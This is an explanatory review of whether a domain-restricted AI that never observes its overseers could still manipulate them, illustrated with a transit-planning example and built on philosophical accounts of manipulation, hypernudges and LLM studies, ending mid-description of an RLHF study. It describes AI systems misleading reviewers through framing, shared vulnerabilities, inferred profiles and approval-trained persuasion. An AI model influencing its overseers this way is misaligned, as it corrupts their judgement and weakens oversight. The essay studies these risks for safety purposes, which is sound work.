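# Feedback and manipulation: whether an AI system that cannot observe its overseers can still influence them

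## A restricted AI system, the words of its tasks and the people who check its work

A domain-restricted AI is a system that works on one technical subject, such as mathematics, protein folding or transport engineering, and whose developers try to keep it from learning about people or itself. Some AI safety researchers favour such systems because deceiving or manipulating people requires some understanding of them. The restriction is never complete, since people write the system's tasks in wording that reflects human purposes, and people read its output. How much this matters may depend on whether the system can also observe how its readers react.

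### Why leave people out

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) made the general case for more work on AI systems that don't use human models. It defined a human model as any model that a system learns from what people say they want, how they behave or what they approve of, or any model that imitates human thinking. One example is a program that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. Much safety research relies on such models because human values are hard to write down, and a system can try to learn them from people instead.

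Their worry about manipulation starts from ordinary programming mistakes. If developers have a sound design for a safe system but introduce a bug, they end up with a system close to the intended design, so they would like all such systems to be safe too. When the intended system has a good psychological model of people, some of the systems close to it are unsafe. The same model that helps a system interpret a request could help it work out what errors its checkers tend to make, which loopholes they would overlook and how they would react if it behaved differently. The central claim of the argument is that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

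Kumar and Garrabrant gave other reasons. A reviewer's approval is better evidence of a good plan when the system did not draw on knowledge of what reviewers approve. A sign error in a system that pursues human values could make it work against those values, whereas the same error in a puzzle-solver would probably do less damage. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might also be able to suffer. They called none of this decisive, and their claim about closeness is informal. They described the distance between designs loosely, as similarity to what the developers intended, and they tested nothing. The claim also concerns what the system knows, regardless of whether it can watch anyone.

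Related proposals differ in how much they would restrict an AI's thinking about people. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an AI that models minds only in ways its developers have approved. They might allow it a somewhat richer picture of its own programmers' intentions, but not one detailed enough for psychological manipulation. A commenter on the entry doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety, and added that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people probably already has something deeply wrong with it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a similar but more practical approach called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure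 that it considered nothing else. Hubinger expected such a model to be far less able to trick people. However, it could not help with research on aligning other AI systems, which requires thinking about people, and it might still build a second, unrestricted model.

Developers can already make a language model ignorant of a chosen subject, within limits. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to remove documents related to biological threats from a model's training data while preserving its general knowledge. A list of suspect terms flagged documents, and a small classifier then examined them. This filtering used about 0.83% as much computation as the training. *DETER* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that such filtering can remain effective even when someone trains the model extensively to recover the knowledge, and that filtering individual word fragments works better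 as models grow.

Both projects concern hazardous technical knowledge, and knowledge of people would be much harder to remove. People wrote nearly all of the text that language models learn from. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), a design from the research organisation LawZero, points out that they wrote it to persuade, entertain or coordinate, and that a model that learns to predict their text also learns how people pursue goals through language. A system that learned English from the internet is therefore not domain-restricted in any strong sense, whatever its job. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training in a computer-generated virtual world instead.

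### What comes in with the task

Even that would leave a gap. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged, under the heading of implicit human models, that tasks that look independent of people still "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". Their main example was public transport. A transit network is for people to use, so it is hard to describe a good one without saying something about people. Abstract puzzles reveal less, but they still carry some trace of whoever designed them.

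The leak can be very small. Holliday, El-Geneidy and Dudek (2024), in *Learning Heuristics for Transit Network Design and Improvement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to lay out transit routes using 32,768 synthetic cities, each with 20 possible stops in a square 30 kilometres across and with randomly generated demand for travel. Passengers appear in the objective as a table of trips and a penalty of 300 seconds for every change of vehicle. For a network that connects every pair of stops with demand between them, the cost to passengers is

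$$C_p = \frac{\sum_{i,j} D_{ij}\,(\tau_{ij} + 300\,n_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} D_{ij}}$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the number of trips between stops $i$ and $j$, $\tau_{ij}$ is the riding time in seconds and $n_{ij}$ is the number of changes. A twenty-minute ride with one change counts as twenty-five minutes. Holliday's thesis, *Applications of deep reinforcement learning to urban transit network design* (2025), gives the reason for the penalty: a change means waiting, and passengers dislike changing even when the wait is short. That is nearly all the psychology the system has. It was enough to produce networks for the Canadian city of Laval that, in simulation, cost up to 19% less than the existing one, and it is hard to see how anyone could fool a reviewer with it.

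*Task vocabulary* means the words or symbols in which people give a system its tasks, including the 300-second penalty and words that presuppose human purposes, such as "passenger" or "comfortable". A *generic human concept* is knowledge about people in general rather than about any particular person, such as the knowledge that people dislike changing buses. Kumar and Garrabrant's accurate predictor of human approval could also be generic, if it described how people in general answer, and it would be much more useful to a manipulator than a transfer penalty. Much of the disagreement about whether generic concepts are harmless arises because some people have in mind simple facts like the dislike of changing buses, while others have in mind detailed knowledge like that in the predictor.

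A *model of a particular person* is information that lets a system predict how one individual will respond, for example that a reviewer distrusts ridership forecasts or never reads past the summary. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) showed in a set of toy environments that a system can get such a model without watching the person. In one of them, a robot has to cross a room where a person named Alice has been moving about, and an unbroken vase stands in the way. Nobody has told the robot to spare the vase. The algorithm considers different things Alice might care about, simulates how she would have acted in each case, and looks for the ones that make the present state of the room likely. If Alice didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken this one by now, so the robot goes around it.

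The researchers helped the method by supplying the rules of the environment and a list of features worth noticing. It also failed when the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken, because the vase's survival then carried no information, and the robot broke it. Still, the robot could infer something about a particular person without ever seeing her do anything. Task files can contain similar traces. For example, a network approved last year is some evidence of what last year's reviewer would approve.

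### One task, three return channels

Kumar and Garrabrant imagined developers asking a powerful AI system to design a transit network for a new city. The developers first test it on invented cities, and it returns sensible-looking designs with supporting metrics and arguments. They must then decide whether to trust it with the real city. Changing the story slightly makes the role of feedback easier to isolate.

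Suppose a city asks a domain-restricted AI to design a bus and rail network. The task requires routes that are comfortable for passengers and a plan that the transport office can approve. The system produces a design and a written report with maps, projected travel times and reasons for its choices. A reviewer in the transport office acts as the *overseer*, a person who reads the system's output and decides whether to accept it, reject it or act on it. The system's training, task and city data stay the same throughout, and only the feedback it receives changes.

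In the first version, the system's part ends when it finishes the report. The reviewer may then approve or reject the plan, but the system receives no feedback either way.

In the second version the system receives one bit, accept or reject, after each report. If the answer is reject, it may submit another.

In the third version, the reviewer holds a full conversation with the system. The reviewer asks why the tram misses the hospital, complains about the budget and asks for a simpler map, and the system processes each message before it replies. Lee (2026) built something close to this in *Large Language Model Assisted Transportation Planning through a Differentiable User Equilibrium Layer*, connecting a language model to open-source planning software so that people with no training in network modelling could run analyses and improve designs in ordinary language. One of the two demonstrations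 was network design under a budget. A system that can hold such a conversation has to handle ordinary language, so the third version makes the restriction somewhat harder to maintain, as well as opening a channel between the reviewer and the system.

*Run-time observation* is whatever a deployed system receives about how people respond to its outputs. It receives nothing in the first version, one bit per report in the second, and the reviewer's own words in the third. *Training-time feedback* is the human responses that developers use to shape a system before they deploy it, or between one version and the next. If reviewers graded thousands of practice reports during training, those grades still affect how the system behaves in the first version, even though it observes nobody there.

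Two more terms come from control engineering. A heater on a timer runs open-loop because it follows a fixed schedule regardless of the room's temperature. A thermostat measures the temperature and adjusts the heating in response, which makes it closed-loop. *Open-loop influence* is influence that a system plans in advance and carries out without observing the person's responses. For example, the system might open the transit report with the shortest travel times and leave the cost overrun to an appendix, because readers generally pay most attention to the first page. *Closed-loop influence* adjusts to the responses the system observes. If the reviewer asks about noise, for instance, the system might emphasize quiet vehicles in every later draft. The *adaptive loop* is the repeated cycle of acting on a person, observing the response and adjusting the next action. None of these terms implies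 dishonesty, since a clear map also influences a reviewer.

### Knowledge, incentive and observation

Whether the transit system could steer its reviewer depends on whether it knows about people, has an incentive to influence them, and observes their responses. It has such an incentive if something in its objective or training favours reports that win approval over reports that do not. Arguments about manipulation often conflate these three properties, but a system can have any of them without the others.

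Suppose a planner has no concept of a reader, but its objective counts acceptances and it receives the single bit of feedback from the second version. It can vary its reports and keep whatever passes, and after enough rounds it may settle on coloured maps and short paragraphs. An incentive and some observation can make up for a system's lack of knowledge, but observation alone cannot. If someone sent the reviewer's verdicts to the network that Holliday and colleagues trained, the routes would stay the same because its cost function has no term for approval.

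LawZero's Scientist AI, as Fornasiere and colleagues describe it, would understand human behaviour in as much depth as possible but have no goals of its own. They want a training process that gives the part of the system that estimates probabilities no feedback on whether its answers led to good or bad results in the world, so that it cannot learn to favour answers for their effects. They describe the work as under way, with parts of the method still open problems. Their approach would remove the incentive to manipulate, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant would remove the knowledge, and the first version of the transit example removes the observation.

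The incentive in that example is easy to overlook because it can come from either the wording of the task or the system's earlier training. The task asks for a plan that the office can approve, so "approve" is both a human concept and the system's target. Deleting the word might not remove the incentive if developers had earlier rewarded the system for reports that graders liked.

Suppose the transit system has generic human concepts and some incentive to get its plans through, and its developers remove run-time observation altogether. Is its knowledge then harmless to the overseer's judgement? This question leaves out harms that don't depend on whether the system is observing anyone, such as the possible suffering of a detailed model of a person. Someone who answers yes holds that generic concepts pose no danger of manipulation until the system can observe a particular person and adjust.

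That answer could be wrong for more than one reason. A system may be able to exploit *shared vulnerabilities*, weaknesses of judgement common to most people, without knowing who is present. If readers in general put too much faith in forecasts with several decimal places, for example, a report full of them will sway whichever reviewer is on duty. Information about the particular reviewer may also reach the system through traces in the task files or through the *outer loop*, the process by which developers test, reject, repair and reselect versions of a system. Even if the knowledge is dangerous on its own, it matters how dangerous it is compared with what the same system could do to the same reviewer after a hundred verdicts or an hour of conversation.

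## What counts as manipulation, and what makes influence targeted

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. If it requires watching a person and adjusting to them, a system without run-time observation can't manipulate anyone, however badly it misleads its readers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People would call most of these tactics manipulation. Philosophers usually distinguish them from both rational persuasion and coercion, but haven't settled what the tactics have in common.

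### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Its example is the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late. She persuades them if she argues that shoppers stay out later in summer or offers overtime pay, and coerces them if she threatens to fire anyone who goes home. In both cases the staff know what she is doing and can take it into account. She manipulates them only if she influences them without their awareness, or in a way that defeats assumptions they would normally be right to make. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets are not manipulative by this definition, because smokers can roughly tell why the warnings are there. They would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to require them so that smokers would take up drinking instead.

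The earlier transit report, which put its cost overrun in an appendix, could fail the same test. A reviewer would normally assume that the order reflects importance. If the system chose the order to get its plan approved, that assumption is false, and the system could have made the choice without ever receiving a reply. Susser and colleagues add that the influencer must intend to hide the influence, which is harder to establish for a machine.

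They describe manipulative practices as typically hidden, exploiting some weakness in how people decide, and targeted at the person. But they count only hiddenness as strictly necessary, and call targeting "an exacerbating condition". They would therefore still count a hidden influence aimed at nobody in particular as manipulation, though they would worry about it less. Many of the weaknesses they describe, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, are so common and predictable that a manipulator needs no information about the individual. Their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), defines online manipulation more narrowly, as using information technology to covertly influence people "by targeting and exploiting" their vulnerabilities. Even this definition does not clearly require knowledge of an individual, since a manipulator can target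 a vulnerability that many people share.

Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as a success concept, meaning that a person who tries to manipulate someone and has no effect has not manipulated anyone. This condition does not require feedback, because success depends on what happens to the target, whether or not the manipulator finds out about it.

The main objection to the account is that most people regard nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues answer that a person who notices the pressure either cannot resist it, and so is coerced, or gives in for a bad reason, and so makes a poor decision that is still their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reply, which requires only that the manipulator's intentions be hidden. This version fits the overseer's position better, because a reviewer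 knows that a report is supposed to influence the decision but may not know what the system was optimising when it wrote the report.

### Trickery and carelessness

Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. The manipulator tries to move one of these "levers" away from its proper setting, for example by lying, tempting or provoking needless panic. The standards are those the manipulator accepts, so someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith is not manipulating anyone.

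Noggle's account requires a manipulator to know a lot. To trick a reviewer in his sense, a system needs some idea of what the reviewer ought to believe and some way of producing a different belief. The account does not require the system to see whether the reviewer adopted that belief.

Critics have offered several counterexamples to the trickery account. Susser and colleagues imagine friends who know that you want to drink less and secretly arrange for you to come across articles about the calories in alcohol. They have manipulated you, but into a better decision. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* adds other cases. A husband who cooks badly tells his wife to eat the meal or he will hurt himself, and it isn't obvious which of her beliefs or feelings he wants to make faulty. A politician who cares nothing for the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it, only to win office.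 The voters respond as reasonable people should, but Klenk still regards the politician as manipulating them.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is a kind of negligence. Manipulators choose their method of influence for some purpose other than helping the other person see what there is reason to do, and they do not care whether it helps with that. They need not want the person to end up mistaken, and they may not realise that they are manipulating.

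The account covers both the politician and the husband, but it is very broad. Suppose developers train the transit system on reviewers' approval, and it learns to give sound, relevant arguments because reviewers approve of them. If a system can be negligent at all, this one may be in the same position as the politician, and every report it writes could count as manipulation even if no reader is ever worse off. Someone who accepts that result should probably conclude that manipulation in this sense is not always a safety problem.

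Klenk's definition does not mention feedback either. If anything, feedback is more useful to a person who cares about revealing reasons than to one who doesn't. A lecturer who wants the class to understand will check whether the students are following, but one who only wants applause could read from a script that has worked before.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

These accounts were made with people in mind, and it is unclear what "intending" or "caring" would mean for a machine. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks the problem into four parts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It focuses on systems that come to manipulate people although no designer wanted them to. It doesn't combine the four parts into one definition, because each is hard to measure and causes difficulties whether included or left out.

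A system has an *incentive* to behave in some way if the behaviour would increase its reward during training. A causal influence diagram can represent this as a graph whose nodes are the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world, and the reward. The system has an incentive to control a fact if a path leads from its decisions to its reward through that fact. In the transit example, the path might run from the report to the reviewer's opinion, then to approval, and then to reward. The path has to exist while the system is learning, but the definition doesn't require it to remain after deployment. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since the system may have had too little data or training to discover it.

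Carroll and colleagues point out that longer planning horizons give more opportunities for manipulation. A recommender system cannot make someone addicted in one step, though one step is enough for clickbait. A long horizon does not require feedback, though the two are easy to confuse. In one of their examples, a recommender draws users into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already invested so much time. A producer could plan the whole series in advance without looking at the viewing figures.

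*Intent*, as they use the term, means that the system does something like reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They review a definition by one of them, Henry Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A rival definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner does not require observation, only that the system performed the action, had other options, and rated none of them higher, given what it believed and wanted. Even Ashton's definition does not require an adaptive loop, since a system could observe a result and never act on the information.

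They instead treat adaptation as evidence of planning. If a system changes its behaviour to keep its influence over someone when circumstances change, planning is a plausible explanation. A system that never gets the chance to adapt might plan just as much, but its planning would be harder to detect.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues note that asking people is an unreliable measure, because they may not understand the system and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Judging *harm* requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which is difficult because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news service keeps them informed. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. By that definition, a program that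 orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster would be manipulative, even though it has to influence pupils to be useful.

### Hypernudges

The hypernudge, a concept from law, comes closest to including continuous feedback. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a way of presenting choices that steers people predictably without forbidding anything or much changing their financial incentives, such as placing salad in front of lasagne. Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, argued that systems built on large amounts of personal data steer people in a similar but far more powerful way.

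Yeung compared a speed hump with Google Maps, both of which a driver can ignore. The hump doesn't change, and it slows ambulances as well as everyone else. When a driver ignores an instruction from Google Maps, the software calculates a new route from the car's new position and the current traffic, and gives another instruction. Regulation scholars say that any control system gathers information, sets a standard, and changes behaviour to meet the standard. In a hypernudge, software does all three in a continuous loop. It refines the choices it presents as the individual's behaviour changes, sends data back to its designers, and makes further adjustments in response to trends across the population. Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, has since described conversational AI similarly, as a controller that acts on a person and measures the response.

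Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, objected that neither Yeung nor later writers had defined “hypernudge” clearly, and that several of the features they emphasised do not distinguish hypernudges from ordinary nudges. One is personalisation. In one study, researchers texted school students about their financial aid applications, and a short script chose the message according to whether the student had started, partly completed or finished the form. Mills saw no reason to call these personal messages anything more than nudges. Hiddenness does not distinguish hypernudges either, since several experiments have found that nudges still work when people know about them.

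Mills proposed instead that hypernudges are systems of nudges that change over time and in response to feedback. A driver who crosses a speed hump at full speed is done with it, but hypernudges "follow" the person, who must keep refusing, with some effort each time, and may only be able to escape by giving up the service. This describes well what an adaptive loop adds, but it doesn't clearly separate hypernudges from other nudges, because the text messages to students also changed over time in response to what each student had done. Mills excluded them for being slow and crude, which suggests that the difference is one of degree. The difference between a reviewer who returns one bit per report and a reviewer who talks to the system for an hour would also be one of degree.

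Google Maps, the standard example of a hypernudge, poses a greater difficulty for defining manipulation by its use of feedback. It observes the driver continuously and responds to every deviation, and its users generally want it to. The hypernudge, as Yeung and Mills defined it, is a powerful form of influence, but whether a given hypernudge manipulates anyone depends on something other than feedback, such as whether its designers have hidden its purpose.

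### Three senses of "targeted"

Part of the appeal of a feedback-based definition comes from the word "targeted", which people use in at least three senses.

Influence may be *aimed at an outcome*, meaning that the influencer chooses a message because of the effect it should have. A speed hump is targeted in this sense, and so is almost any advertisement. The influencer has to predict the effect, and feedback is more useful when the prediction is less reliable. An official who has seen many speed humps, for example, can order another without measuring its effect.

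Influence may also be *fitted to a group*. Susser and colleagues recount that Uber employees adopted female personas when messaging drivers, most of whom were men, because experiments had suggested that male drivers would respond to them more. Fitting a message to a group requires feedback on how its members have responded before, but that feedback need not come from the person being influenced. The company can use earlier drivers' responses to write to a new driver, knowing only that he belongs to the group. The adjustments for population-wide trends that Yeung describes work the same way.

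Finally, influence may be *fitted to an individual*, which requires information about that individual, but this information can be collected beforehand. According to news reports that Susser and colleagues cite, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have profiled about 220 million American voters from 5,000 pieces of data. A campaign could use such a profile to write one letter to one voter and never hear back, so the influence would be individually fitted but still open-loop. Susser and colleagues do not claim to know how much difference the firm's methods made.

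Feedback becomes hard to replace when the relevant fact about a person keeps changing or shows only in their reactions. An Australian newspaper reported in 2017 that a leaked Facebook document described how the company could tell from activity on its platform when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook denied that it offered tools for targeting advertisements on that basis. A profile compiled a year earlier would do little to help find such a moment. Similarly, there may be no record of which objection a reviewer will raise to a particular plan, because the reviewer has not thought of it yet.

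People can also believe that a message fits them individually when it fits nearly everyone. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) described a demonstration in his introductory psychology class. The 39 students filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and he promised each of them a short personality description. A week later, each student received a typed sheet with their name on it. All the sheets contained the same 13 statements, which Forer had taken largely from a newsstand astrology book. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." He seated the students apart so that nobody could see a neighbour's sheet.

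The students rated how well the description revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Sixteen gave it 5, eighteen gave it 4, four gave it 3 and one gave it 2. The mean is 4.26, which Dickson and Kelly (1985) round to 4.3 in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*. On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves. All but one also rated the questionnaire at 4 or 5, although it had contributed nothing to the descriptions, and the student who accepted only five statements still rated it at 4. Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024) describes a short online version for teaching that 2,269 students took across five cohorts.

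Forer personalised the sheets only by adding each student's name. He knew the students but didn't use their answers, and he would have given the same text to any class. However, the experiment measured whether people recognised themselves in a description, not whether they acted on it. It also had no group that received genuine individual descriptions, so it cannot show that generic text works as well as fitted text. The students' teacher had promised them that the descriptions were personal, which probably helped. A transit report could get some of the same effect by claiming to pay special attention to the reviewer's concerns about cost, since most reviewers have them.

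Three weeks later, when the students all knew about the trick, Forer asked them to recall their ratings. Of the 16 students present who had rated the description 5, eight remembered giving a lower rating. Nobody in the class remembered giving a higher rating than they had given. This supports Carroll and colleagues' doubts about measuring covert influence by asking people afterwards.

### Five hard cases

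The accounts give different verdicts on some kinds of influence and agree on others.

| Case | Adaptive loop? | Hidden influence | Trickery | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forged letter, sent once | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A broadcast advertisement | No | If its purpose is hidden | If the advertiser thinks the desire unfounded | If chosen only because it sells |
| A salesperson who reads the customer | Yes | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | Depends on the use |
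| A click-maximising program with no concept of a person | Yes | No, for lack of intent | No, for lack of intent | Perhaps |
| An honest tutor who adapts to a pupil | Yes | No | No | No |

Suppose someone forges a letter from the hospital to the transport office, saying that the hospital does not want a tram stop, then posts it and leaves the country. The forger will never learn whether anyone read it. If the reviewer moves the stop because of the letter, this counts as manipulation on every account. Yet on a strict reading of Ashton's definition, the forger did not intend the result, since the forger cannot observe it. That seems a good reason not to make observation a general condition of intent.

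Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether broadcast advertising is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics such as Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp think advertising can manipulate when it does something other than inform, while Robert Arrington argued that it very seldom manipulates. A commercial that everyone recognises as a commercial is not obviously hidden influence. Paid product placement in a film is a better candidate, and Susser and colleagues list it among familiar forms of manipulation. The dispute concerns the content and openness of the advertisement, and neither side bases its argument on the fact that a broadcaster cannot see the audience.

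Two salespeople can both have a full adaptive loop, observing the customer and adjusting what they do, but use it for different purposes. One hears that the customer has three children and shows them a larger car. The other notices that the customer winces at the word "budget", and keeps mentioning cheaper models in a pitying tone until the customer buys an expensive one to save face. Only the second salesperson looks like a manipulator, because of what the adjustments were for.

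The click-maximising program is the hardest case to classify. It tests headlines and keeps whichever get clicks, so it may end up exploiting a weakness it cannot represent. Carroll and colleagues would say that it has an incentive, but it is doubtful whether it has intent. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) discusses a similar real practice, in which a designer who only wants a "good" web page lets software test variants on visitors and automatically adopt the winner. The winning page may use exploitative tricks that nobody chose, which the post treats as a problem for any theory that requires bad intentions. Klenk's account fits the case better, because nothing in the process selects for revealing reasons, although it is odd to call a program negligent when it could not have cared.

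Whether such a program manipulates or merely does what a manipulator would do matters little in practice to an overseer, since the reviewer's judgement suffers in the same way. Like the planner that settles on coloured maps, the program needs feedback only to discover what works. After that, the winning headline would probably keep attracting readers even if someone disconnected the click data.

The honest tutor observes a pupil more closely than any of the others observe their targets, and adjusts every explanation to the pupil. This is not manipulation under any of the three accounts, as long as the tutor is open about the aim and chooses explanations because they help the pupil understand.

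An adaptive loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, since the forger manipulates without one and the tutor uses one without manipulating. It therefore does not belong in the definition, though some tactics may require it. Irving cannot really nag Tonya unless he can notice whether she has given in; otherwise he is just sending reminders on a schedule. A system without run-time observation could not use such tactics, but it could still hide things, deceive and exploit shared vulnerabilities.

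The feedback loop affects how well manipulation works. Susser and colleagues expect hidden influence to be more effective the more closely it fits the person, and Mills plausibly explains this by the burden of refusing repeatedly. Both arguments are conceptual, without measurements of the difference in effectiveness. Such a measurement is needed to support the claim that generic human concepts are harmless until a system can observe its overseer, because under all three accounts a single fixed report can manipulate its reader.

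## The argument that influence needs feedback, premise by premise

A single fixed report can manipulate its reader, but a system that has never observed that reader may not know what to put in it. This is the idea behind the argument that influence needs feedback, which has four premises:

1. A task vocabulary carries only generic human concepts.
2. Steering a particular overseer depends on facts about that overseer.
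3. A system can learn those facts only by observing the overseer's responses.
4. The domain-restricted system observes none of those responses.

Therefore, the system cannot steer its overseer.

In the transit example, the system might know that passengers dislike changing vehicles and that the office has to approve the plan. It would not know that this reviewer distrusts ridership forecasts. The reviewer's comments would reveal that, but the system never receives any if its work ends with the report. If the argument is sound, developers can write tasks in ordinary words as long as they keep reviewers' replies from reaching the system.

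The conclusion rules out any steering at all without feedback. Someone could reject it and still accept the weaker claim that a system steers less well without feedback, which might be true even if every premise has exceptions.

### Conversation as a control system

*The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) provides the best support for the argument, although it is about chatbots that companies or governments might use to influence people. Such a chatbot would try to influence the user, sense the user's reaction, adjust its tactics to be more persuasive, and repeat the cycle for as long as the conversation lasts. Salespeople do much the same when a customer hesitates.

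Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat. The user corresponds to the house, and the sponsor's goal, such as a sale, corresponds to the chosen temperature. The user's replies, perhaps along with tone of voice, facial expressions and pupil size, serve as the thermometer reading. The chatbot chooses its next message based on how far the user still seems to be from the sponsor's goal.

A newspaper or a television broadcast has no such sensor. Rosenberg compares even social media campaigns, which can target particular groups, to buckshot, and says conversational agents could be more like "heat seeking missiles". Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, adds that every salesperson knows conversation works better than a brochure or a video, because it earns the customer's trust and uncovers their reservations. A brochure can answer the most common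 reservations, but it has no way to detect which one a particular customer has.

Applying Rosenberg's account to the transit system extends it, because Rosenberg was not writing about domain-restricted AI. The extended argument would be that if a chatbot's power comes from the loop, a system without one should be weak. A transit system that receives no replies would be like the brochure.

However, brochures do sell things, and the thermostat supports the argument less than it seems to. A thermostat can keep a house warm without any information about the insulation or the weather because it measures the temperature. But the argument depends on the claim that knowledge can never make up for a lack of measurement, and a heater on a timer is a counterexample. If the person who set the timer knew the house and the climate well, the rooms would be warm enough on most days, though not in an unexpected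 cold spell.

Rosenberg's chatbots also have advantages other than feedback. Platforms would supply them with data about the user's interests, values and background, and developers would probably train them on sales tactics and psychology. Rosenberg's account combines these advantages with feedback and includes no measurements, so it can't show how much of the chatbots' power comes from feedback. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar tightening of the feedback loop in conversational AI, but presents it as a hypothesis about what the design makes possible, not a demonstrated difference in effect.

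Rosenberg (2026) describes fake articles and deepfake videos as genuine risks, but not nearly as dangerous as AI that observes people and adapts to them. A fake article doesn't respond to its reader, so Rosenberg evidently thinks that influence without feedback can do harm.

### How each premise can fail

The claim that a task vocabulary carries only generic concepts is true of some systems. In the network that Holliday and colleagues trained, for example, the closest thing to psychology was a penalty for changing vehicles. But developers who want a system to read its tasks in ordinary language would probably start from a language model. Its training data may include planning guidelines, minutes of public meetings and even articles by the reviewer, in which case its knowledge would no longer be generic.

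Generic knowledge about people can also be powerful. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model could predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers. In a field experiment, researchers change something in a real setting and see what people do. The predictions were 78% accurate, though the model had particular difficulty with experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The model may have read about some of the experiments during training, so the figure could overstate how well it predicts new ones. Even so, a system could have this ability without knowing anything about the person who will read its report.

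The premise that steering depends on facts about the overseer is ambiguous. Whether a report sways the reviewer depends on what the reviewer is like, but the system may not have to know what the reviewer is like. A forged letter from the hospital works only if the reviewer trusts the hospital, but the forger can count on that without having met the reviewer, because nearly any reviewer would. The same is true of dark patterns, which are interface designs that pressure or trick users into choices they might not otherwise make. An online shop can show every visitor the same countdown timer, because most people overvalue things that seem about to run out. *AI Watchdog* (2026) contrasts conventional dark patterns with conversational ones, which a system can generate from the preceding dialogue and personalise to the user. The conversational kind may well be harder to resist, but designers used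 the fixed kind for years before chatbots could personalise them.

A system that relies on shared vulnerabilities does need to know roughly what they are. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared people's responses in three foreign-policy experiments with responses simulated by language models. The simulations recovered the direction of the human responses, both for people deciding alone and for groups, although the match varied between tasks and the simulations could misjudge the size of an effect. Direction matters more than size when choosing between two versions of a report, because it is enough to know which version more readers will accept. An unusual reviewer might still react the other way, and without feedback the system would not find out.

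An AI system can also learn about a person without observing their responses. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, based on their posts, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and about 90% of the identifications it made were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had linked their real identities in their profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

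The agent never exchanged a message with any of them. A domain-restricted AI without web access couldn't repeat the search, but it could do the earlier step of extracting facts about a person's career, interests and habits from ordinary text. For example, a transit planning file might contain the reviewer's emails and comments on last year's network, from which the system could learn that the reviewer distrusts ridership forecasts. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* distinguishes between adapting within the current conversation, retrieving stored information about the user, and changing the model's parameters. Blocking the reviewer's replies prevents the first but leaves the other two possible.

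The last premise, that the system observes no responses, is true by design once developers have blocked every reply. But they may already have used people's responses to train the system. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained language models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 earlier experiments. On studies left out of training, their best model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than those of the model they had started from. This training taught the model to predict people's answers but did not reward it for influencing anyone.

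Training on approval can also teach influence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. A second model, trained to imitate human ratings, usually does the rating. In one experiment, this rater was trained on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users, who compare answers from two AI systems on a website. The language model had to answer a question about a long passage and argue for its answer. The researchers then hired other people to judge the answers, with access to the passage but only three minutes per question.

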